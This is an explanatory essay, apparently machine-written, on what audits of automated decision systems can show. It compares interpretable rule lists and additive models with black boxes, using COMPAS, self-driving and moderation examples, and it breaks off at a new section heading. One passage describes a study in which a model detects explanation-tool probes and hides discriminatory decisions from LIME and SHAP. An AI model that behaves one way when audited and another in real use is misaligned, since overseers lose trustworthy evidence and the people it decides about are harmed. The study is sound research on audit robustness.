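# Transparent and black-box decision models in safety-critical automation: what audits can and cannot show

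## What it means to audit an automated decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that turn information about a case into an action, or a score that someone acts on, without a person making each choice. They steer cars, remove social media posts, approve loans and rate prisoners' risk of rearrest. In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria. How much an audit can establish depends partly on whether anyone can read how the system reaches its outputs. Engineers, regulators and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether systems that can do serious harm should be readable.

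### Rules, fitted models and neural networks

The central part of each system is its decision model, which maps an input to an output. The simplest kind is a rule written by hand. A platform might block every post containing a listed word, or a car might brake whenever an object is within a set distance of its path. Anyone with the text of the rule can work out what it will do in an untested case.

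A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead, and some learned models are just as easy to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from Florida records by searching for the list that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the list includes an extra rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

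Another algorithm that Rudin describes produces scorecards. On one of them, release from prison between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, release at 40 or older subtracts one, and three other items concern prior arrests. A total of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk of rearrest within three years, and a total of 4 to 95.3%. Researchers call such models interpretable because a person can read and follow the whole decision rule.

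A neural network is a learned model that passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine the result. An engineer can print out every weight but would learn almost nothing from them about why the network labelled one shape a pedestrian and another a shadow.

### Secret, incomprehensible, or both

Pedreschi (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, uses "black box" for a decision model that is either secret or incomprehensible to the people with a stake in it. Rudin also separates these two obstacles, distinguishing proprietary functions from functions too complicated for any human to understand.

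COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret without being especially complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, with no machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner disclosed it. (With more than 130 inputs, following it would still take some patience.)

In August 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA released the weights of its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super, which anyone may download and adapt for commercial use. The model has about 34 billion weights, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, and nobody can follow the rule they encode. NVIDIA advertises "inspectable decisions" because the model writes out a line of reasoning along with each planned path. But that text is another output of the same network, so an auditor would have to test whether it matches the computation behind the path. Similarly, in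 January 2026 the social media company X published the code that ranks posts in its feed. The documentation said the company had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A neural network now predicts which posts a user will engage with, so readers of the code can see how the parts connect but not why one post outranks another.

Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. A court order or a licence condition can end secrecy, but disclosing a model does not make it understandable if its own engineers cannot follow it.

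### What makes an examination an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that some authors mean a check of compliance and others a targeted test of one aspect of a system, such as bias. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) takes an older engineering definition from the standards body IEEE, in which an audit is an independent evaluation of conformance to regulations, plans and specifications. *AI auditing* (2024) adds that the assessment must contribute to holding someone accountable, which excludes many academic studies of fairness or safety in the abstract. A clear description of any particular audit therefore states what claim it checks, who does the checking, what access they have, and what standard they apply.

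An audit starts with the claim being audited, because the claim determines what counts as evidence. "This car never enters a junction on red" and "this car injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do" are both safety claims, but an auditor would test them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises what a system does, and includes both in an audit.

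The same paper uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example when discussing who does the checking. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

An audit standard can be inadequate even when the auditor is independent and competent. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA evidence, and argues that an audit can plausibly comply with the relevant standard without producing what its writers intended. It cites similar findings about New York City's law on hiring software, where an audit can meet the legal requirements but test incompletely for bias. A reader who doesn't know the criteria can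 therefore conclude little from the fact that a system passed an audit.

Auditability is a separate notion. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term for features of a system and the processes around it that make an audit possible, such as adequate records, whether or not anyone carries one out.

### Levels of access

The technical literature is most useful on the question of what access an auditor has. The usual scheme for classifying access comes from software security, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extend it to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their labels describe what the auditor may do, so an auditor can have "white-box" access to a network that is still a black box in the sense of being incomprehensible. A plainer division is between query access, where the auditor may only send inputs and see outputs, and inside access, where the auditor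 may also see weights, internal activity or training data.

| Access | Label in Casper and colleagues | What the auditor gets | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Test sets; hand-made attempts to provoke failures |
| Partial inside access | Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output | Searches for failures guided by those probabilities |
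| Full access to the model | White-box | Weights, the network's internal activity on each input, permission to retrain | Much stronger searches for failures; study of internal mechanisms; retraining to expose dormant abilities |
| Access to how it was made | Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design choice |

The first three rows are cumulative, and the last is separate. An auditor can have every weight of a model without having seen a single training example, so transparency of logic (seeing the rule) is different from transparency of data (seeing what the rule was built from and runs on).

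Papers define these access labels less consistently than the table suggests. Permission to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it a little further on the auditor's own data, counts as grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), white-box access for Casper and colleagues, and outside-the-box access for Brundage and colleagues. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means the logs and settings available to a company that runs somebody else's model, without any model internals, while a regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with only inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had. Because the labels vary, an audit report should probably list what the auditor could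 access as well as giving the label.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) measures the strength of an auditor's access by how close it brings them to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving cost aside. It argues that query access should be the minimum, since even that yields evidence about the actual system under audit. Outside auditors often get little more. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, evaluators of the leading general-purpose AI models rarely if ever received training data or model internals, and that developers decided what to give them.

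### How a driving system and a moderation pipeline work

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving system as a chain of modules. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and localisation works out where the car is on a map. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds, planning generates a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can inspect what the modules pass to each other, such as a box drawn around a cyclist, so an investigator can look for which stage went wrong, even when a module is itself a neural network. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to a path or to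 the controls. Developers train the whole model together, typically first to imitate human drivers and then, by trial and reward, to handle rare and dangerous situations. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

Many designs fall somewhere in between, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says the popular contrast between a rule-bound Waymo and an end-to-end Tesla is greatly exaggerated. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its model end to end but also has it produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. The model also uses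 learned embeddings, which are long strings of numbers with no agreed meaning. An auditor therefore learns less from the label "end-to-end" than from finding out which readable intermediate outputs exist and how far the car's path depends on them.

A moderation pipeline combines several filters with human judgment. One filter compares each upload with lists of banned words or with digital fingerprints of files that moderators have already ruled on. Users try to evade it by changing the speed of a soundtrack or adding glitter to an image. For material that matches nothing, platforms use classifiers, which are learned models that score, from 0 to 1, whether a post is hate speech, for example. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a platform that automatically removes anything above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. A higher threshold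 means fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations. Users can then appeal, and platforms tend to automate this stage less because it serves as a check on the others. The outcome for a post thus depends on a score, a threshold and sometimes a reviewer or an appeal, so even a perfectly readable classifier would account for only part of it.

Content moderation is less obviously high stakes than driving, but it is safety critical in the broad sense used by Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), he extended the engineers' term from aircraft autopilots and train brakes to algorithms that decide loans or rank search results, arguing that their decisions affect lives. Whether the police learn of a credible death threat may depend on a classifier, and automated moderation can make many mistakes at once. In March 2021, a bug on Twitter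 led to suspensions of up to 12 hours for users who had typed the word "Memphis".

An auditor can establish more facts about a crash than about whether a post was wrongly removed. Investigators may argue for years about blame, but they can usually agree that the car hit the cyclist and roughly how fast it was going. Whether a removal was a mistake depends on how one reads the policy. Posts that discuss hate speech look much like hate speech, communities reclaim slurs, and TSPA acknowledges that even the best-informed labellers sometimes have to make a judgment call. A moderation system's error rate therefore measures how often it disagrees with somebody's labels. Unlike a fatal crash, though, a mistaken removal is reversible, because the platform can restore the post.

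### The older common view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* in 2013. In it Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's head, summarised what he took to be a common view among specialists, though he doubted that he could identify a consensus. His first main claim is that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but a system open to human inspection allows further checks. His second is that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent.

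The further checks are clearest in logic-based programs, where each statement has a precise meaning. Engineers can look for contradictions and sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They have done so, at least in part, for flight controls, rail controls and pacemakers. Testing cannot provide such a proof for a neural network, because testers cannot try every possible input. But a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use, a point Muehlhauser took from the computer scientist John Fox. This is a serious limitation on public roads, where conditions are hard to foresee.

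Muehlhauser based the claim about capability on expert statements and a chart that covered only a handful of methods. He also raised doubts about the whole scheme. A logical system of 200 rules may be easier to understand than a statistical network of 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether this holds at 100,000 of each, and he wondered how much of what people call transparency comes from a good user interface. Winfield, who quoted the essay approvingly four years later, added that existing certification methods assume a system will never change, so a system that keeps learning after approval invalidates its certificate.

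Current positions differ mainly in how they treat the supposed conflict between capability and transparency. Rudin and others who favour interpretable models argue that high-stakes decisions do not usually require sacrificing one for the other, and they want models that people can read wherever these perform as well as black boxes. A second position holds that measured results, such as injuries per million miles or wrongful removals per thousand posts, should decide whether a system is acceptable, regardless of how it works internally. A third accepts a learned model but surrounds it with limits that people can read. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), for example, describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, although that layer is itself partly built from AI.

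## The case for models that people can read

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also builds them. She starts by criticising the usual alternative, which is to keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its decisions after they are made. This post-hoc explanation is often a simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. For instance, a bank might use a neural network to decide on loan applications, fit a short formula to the network's decisions, and use the formula to tell rejected applicants that late payments counted against them.

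### Rudin's argument

If the short formula gave the same answer as the network for every possible applicant, the bank could replace the network with the formula and have a model that people can read. So if the bank needs the network, the formula must give a different answer for some applicants. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10% of the time. An applicant cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

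This argument is sound, but it shows only that there are errors somewhere. They might be rare, or occur only for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has, and people rely on imperfect approximations all the time. Rudin's more damaging point is that a formula can match a black box's outputs and still be wrong about how the black box produced them. In the criminal records she has studied, age and past offences both correlate with race. A formula based on race could therefore imitate a model that uses only age and past offences, and it would wrongly give race as the reason a black person was rated high risk.

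Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and it may take no account of race beyond those correlations. (Whether its mistakes fall equally on black and white defendants is a separate question, which an auditor can answer without opening the model.)

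An explanation can also be accurate but nearly useless. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but they don't show what the network did with those parts. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog.

With an interpretable model, people can read the rule that produces the decision, so they don't depend on a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge and leaves judges to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would if they could read the model. She adds that short models leave less room for clerical error. If clerks get 1% of COMPAS's 130-odd inputs wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

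In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for outputs that people can easily check. Her earlier paper also contains a weaker version, which would only require companies selling black boxes to report how well interpretable methods did on the same problem. Either version would change companies' incentives. At present a company can profit from a secret score and has little reason to look for a three-line replacement that anybody could copy.

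Much of the dispute is about how often the rule's condition holds. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she allows that some may exist. A critic could also object to an earlier step in her argument by saying that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but good enough.

### How popular explanation methods mislead

Two of the most widely used explanation methods are LIME and SHAP. Both try to say how much each input contributed to a particular decision, and both need only query access. LIME takes the case in question, makes many slightly altered copies, runs them through the black box, and fits a small linear formula g to the outputs. It chooses the g that minimises

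Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, x′ is an altered copy, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case, and Ω penalises long formulas. The common version of SHAP works in much the same way, but it takes its weights from game theory, so that the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

LIME's weak point is the altered copies it makes by adding random noise to each input, which can produce, say, a defendant with minus 0.4 prior offences. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built a classifier that decides purely on race or, for a set of German loan applications, purely on gender, and trained a second model to tell real cases from altered copies. Their system applied the discriminatory rule to any case that looked real and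 a harmless rule to anything that looked like a copy. Decisions on real cases were therefore based on race or gender, while the explanations from LIME and SHAP, which learn mostly from the copies, generally pointed to innocuous inputs. The researchers tested this on data covering 6,172 Florida defendants, crime in 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German borrowers.

Other researchers have tried to repair the methods, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a variant intended to foil this particular attack. But developers see the auditor's tools first and can design new attacks around each repair, so auditors who rely on repairs will keep needing new ones. Still, the attack requires somebody who intends to deceive, so it is little evidence of how explanations perform when everyone is honest.

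*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where no one is trying to deceive. Its theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate effects, each input gets the same score that it would get on its own.

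The trouble is easiest to see in a model with a single input, such as income. By completeness, income's score must equal this applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. If the model gives the applicant a 60% chance of approval and the average is also 60%, the score is zero. The score contains no information about the slope of the model's curve at the applicant's income, so a rise in income might help the applicant, hurt them or do nothing. Many people would nevertheless take a score of zero to mean that income makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials that made this inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with scores near zero had no effect on patients' survival.

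The general result concerns someone who uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising an input raises the output or that it lowers it. For model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting the effect when it is there, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting its absence. A coin toss achieves equality, so the guarantee is no better than guessing. The proof works by construction. For any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

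To test whether the failures described by the worst-case theorem occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied the inputs one at a time, and checked whether the scores had predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope directly, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds to the theory by showing that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when several inputs are correlated. It also shows that scores for groups of inputs can succeed where scores for single inputs fail.

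These findings seriously weaken the case for attaching a SHAP chart to a black box and calling it transparent, but they weaken the case for studying a black box from outside much less. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a real effect of a ten-pixel watermark on a model's output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Rudin also concedes that explanations can help with debugging. She mentions a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicates the type of machine, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

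### Running one person through a rule list

Rudin would replace an explained black box with a model like the three-rule list that matches COMPAS. For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule does not apply because it covers only men aged 18 to 20. The second covers people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, so the list predicts that police will arrest her again within two years, and the third rule is not used. She can see that she would have received the opposite prediction with one prior offence fewer or at the age of 24. If a clerk had put someone else's offence on her record, she would know at once that the mistake had caused the prediction.

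The same list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record. Many people would find this objectionable, and they can object to it because they can read the list.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared rule lists with COMPAS on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They divided the data into ten parts and repeatedly learned a list from nine and tested it on the tenth. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. More complicated methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did no better. Both the lists and COMPAS were wrong about one defendant in three, and both had error rates that differed between black and white defendants. The comparison shows that the extra questions in COMPAS add no measurable accuracy on this dataset,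 but not that either tool is good enough to help decide who stays in jail. Angelino and colleagues say that their lists are unsuitable for making policy as they stand, because they are not causal and do not account for the different harms of jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone who reoffends.

The algorithm can also prove that no other list made from the same conditions scores better on the training data, which bears on Rudin's proposed rule. It builds lists one condition at a time and calculates the lowest error that any completion of each unfinished list could achieve. If that error is worse than that of the best list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its completions. The proof is complete when no candidates remain. A regulator who asks whether a company tried hard enough to find an interpretable model could therefore get a definite answer about rule lists, though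 the proof does not cover other kinds of readable model.

### Additive models and the patients with asthma

Three rules are too crude for many problems. Additive models allow much more detail while keeping the effect of each input separate. Such a model has one curve per input. To get a prediction, one reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

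Terms with two inputs appear as heat maps instead of curves and capture cases where one input changes the effect of another. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the total score into a probability.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict which of them would die. A doctor could check its predictions with a pocket calculator. The baseline is about −2.2, equivalent to a 10% risk. For an 86-year-old, age adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else is neutral, the total is −0.85 and the risk is about 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27 instead, and the risk is about 19%.

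The curves do not have to follow a preset shape, such as a straight line. The program builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only one input, then uses the remaining errors to choose pairs of inputs to add. In the pneumonia model, it chose ten of 1,035 possible pairs. Microsoft Research's current version of the method is the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as an additive model whose explanation of each prediction is exact.

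Caruana and colleagues chose pneumonia because of a large 1990s project that used the same kind of data. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, so that hospitals could admit those and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but another program, which learned readable rules, produced one stating that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A system that relied on this pattern would have classed them as low risk and suggested sending them home.

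The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct that error, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line, even though it was markedly less accurate on one of the project's datasets.

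Twenty years later, the new additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. This time the researchers could see the problem on the graph and could fix it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. The 1990s project had missed both. The graph for heart rate also looked odd, because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had entered every normal reading as zero.

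This is probably the best single example in favour of readable models, but it also shows that they depend on readers who can spot their errors. The additive model learned the misleading pattern as readily as any black box would. Doctors recognised it as misleading because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and people often miss errors in models they can read. Large models are also harder to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which an expert with patience could go through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it has more than 4,000 terms. They presented only the six largest for each of three patients. Readers can still inspect any term, but it's doubtful that anybody could follow the whole model.

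### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, although most people who use black boxes for serious decisions would say they do so because black boxes are more accurate. To show how people came to believe in the trade-off, she reproduces a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA on which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart is not based on any measurements, and its axes have no units.

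Some evidence at least partly supports the case for readable models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves prediction. How much the last 10% matters depends on the problem, and in medicine it might matter a great deal.

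Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. A benchmark with fixed data cannot measure this benefit. However, this evidence comes from a single project, described by someone who worked on it.

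### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin has a theoretical reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist, which concerns what researchers call the Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model that does nearly as well as the best one:

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the extra error we accept. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 21% wrong.

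When outcomes are noisy, the set of good models tends to be large. Whether someone gets arrested in the next two years, for example, depends partly on chance and on facts that appear in no database, so the data cannot distinguish between many different models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which such a set must contain a simpler model. If all possible models were points on a map, and no point were more than ten kilometres from a simple model, any circle with a radius greater than ten kilometres would contain a simple model. A larger set of good models is therefore more likely to include a simple one.

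Mapping a Rashomon set directly is usually impractical, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms score about the same on the data, the set is probably large. Scores are similar quite often. In an audit based on a stroke trial, for instance, four kinds of model scored almost alike.

This argument does not fully support Rudin's conclusion. A function can be mathematically simple but still too hard for a person to follow. A simple function may also exist but be very hard to find. *Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that computing a Rashomon set is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on all large problems. The argument also gives no reason to expect a simple, accurate model where outcomes are nearly certain. A good image classifier should correctly identify whether a photograph contains a chair more than 99% of the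 time, and there may be no simple rule that comes close to that accuracy.

The Rashomon set also complicates the case for interpretable models, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. People can see how a readable model reached its decision, but another readable model with the same accuracy might have treated the same person differently, for other reasons. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this variety as an advantage, since experts can search the set for a fairer or more sensible model without losing accuracy. It also points out that even when an algorithm trades accuracy against simplicity during training, the resulting models may not involve such a trade-off. Someone still has to choose a model and justify that choice to people whom another model would have treated differently.

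### What recent comparisons on tables show

The best evidence comparing readable and black-box models comes from tabular data, meaning data that would fit in a spreadsheet with a meaningful label on each column. Most comparisons use a measure called AUC. For a model that predicts deaths, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

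Two papers from 2026 provide useful comparisons beyond the two hospital datasets of Caruana and colleagues. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues tested how well ten kinds of model could identify people in a US health survey who had had a heart attack. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* covers 40 datasets on various subjects.

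| Comparison | Data | AUC of additive model with pairs | AUC of best black box tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | Pneumonia deaths, 14,199 patients | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Hospital readmission, about 297,000 patients | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attacks, 442,067 people | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | Average over 40 datasets | 0.9188 | 0.9174 |

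The pneumonia row omits the old neural networks, but the additive model was as accurate as the best of them, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a conference talk. In the last row, 16 of the 40 datasets were synthetic, and the additive model did especially well on those. The published averages imply that the best black box was ahead on the 24 real datasets, but only by about 0.001.

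Differences this small would rarely matter in practice, and other choices, such as which inputs to include, matter much more. Many earlier papers using the same survey as the heart study had reported an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could reproduce that figure with all ten models, but only by including two inputs that tend to follow from a heart condition: a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between the additive model and the best black box. This finding did not come from reading the additive model, because the researchers had sorted the inputs by hand before they fitted anything.

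The additive model's readability was of limited help with fairness. With a single cut-off, the model detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to about one by editing the model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. But setting a separate cut-off for each sex worked about as well, and did so equally well on a black box. The readable model did help diagnose the gap. Removing sex from the model altogether still left a gap of about four points, and the pairs of features it had learned included sex with age, general health and smoking.

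A newer kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, has provided evidence against Rudin's claim. Developers train one large network in advance, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then gives it the labelled rows of a new table, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. In mid-2025, the leading entries on the benchmark described in *TabArena* (2025) were mostly neural networks and boosted trees that users had to train on each dataset. By November 2026, foundation models led both TabArena, which has 51 datasets, and the larger BeyondArena, which has 142. Progress has been so quick that the model reported in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked only 11th out of 99 on TabArena, even though it scored well above the system it was built from.

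Rudin told the Senate that tabular problems "do not benefit from complex models like deep learning". That no longer holds as a general statement. It is less clear how much accuracy one now gives up by choosing an additive model, because these benchmarks use Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another and not by how much. A model that always won by 0.001 would have an excellent rating. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two foundation models, and neither beat the additive model by more than 0.001, but newer versions have since overtaken both. One of the two took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the additive model.

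In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the explainable boosting machine was the best interpretable model at predicting quantities. It also beat XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, but other black boxes still did better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations both did well at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no questions, which include most of the decisions Rudin writes about, no method was consistently best, and the researchers could not reliably choose one from the dataset properties they measured. An organisation that wants the best readable model will therefore have to try several methods, and those that aim for very short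 rules take much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

Billa and colleagues also warn that researchers often run comparisons to introduce their own new method, which can bias the results. This warning applies to several studies on both sides of this dispute, including some of Rudin's.

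On tabular data, how much accuracy a readable model gives up depends a good deal on how short it has to be. In the 40-dataset comparison, the more compact interpretable models trailed the leaders by an average of 0.006 to 0.014 AUC. When defenders of interpretable models say that nothing is lost, they sometimes mean a scorecard with five numbers and sometimes a set of several dozen graphs. The evidence for the graphs is broader, while the evidence for the scorecard comes from particular problems, such as predicting rearrest or seizures in critically ill patients. For seizures, Rudin's laboratory and neurologists developed a points score called 2HELPS2B, which Rudin reports is as accurate as any black box that anyone could build from the same data.

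### Images and language

A single pixel has no meaning, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin accepts that images, speech and text need very complex models, and for images she proposes making part of the network readable. Her main example is ProtoPNet, which classifies birds. During training it selects small patches of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it scores how closely patches resemble each prototype, computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total. A user can compare the matched patches side by side and see how much each contributed to the total. These contributions are the actual final steps of the calculation. According to Rudin, such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

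ProtoPNet improves on a saliency map but reveals less than a rule list. Its readable part begins only after many layers of arithmetic have turned each image patch into a string of numbers, and the network learns its own measure of resemblance. A user can see that the network matched this bird's throat to that sparrow's throat, but not whether it did so because of the colour, the texture, the lighting or a flaw in the photograph. ProtoPNet is therefore not interpretable if the term means that a person can follow the whole decision rule. Rudin uses a broader definition that varies with the field, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with light constraints on their form. That is reasonable, but it makes "interpretable models are just as accurate" a weaker claim about images than about tabular data.

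In her Senate statement, Rudin suggests that networks of this kind could help with medical imaging, face recognition and object recognition in self-driving cars. But tracking a cyclist through rain is very different from naming the species in a still photograph, and labelling objects is only one part of driving. She offers no counterpart to ProtoPNet for language.

The rule she proposes to regulators covers tabular data with uncertain outcomes, so it would not apply to a driving network or a hate-speech classifier. Even if a legislature extended the rule to such systems, it would not prohibit any of them until somebody built a readable alternative and showed that it performed as well. Her weaker proposal would affect these systems more, since a company would at least have to try interpretable methods and publish how much worse they performed.

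## The case for judging systems by their results

Rudin would accept a black box only where nobody can build a readable model that works as well. People who judge systems by their results give readability much less weight. They think a system's rate of harm is what matters to a patient or a pedestrian, and researchers can measure that rate without understanding how the system works.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

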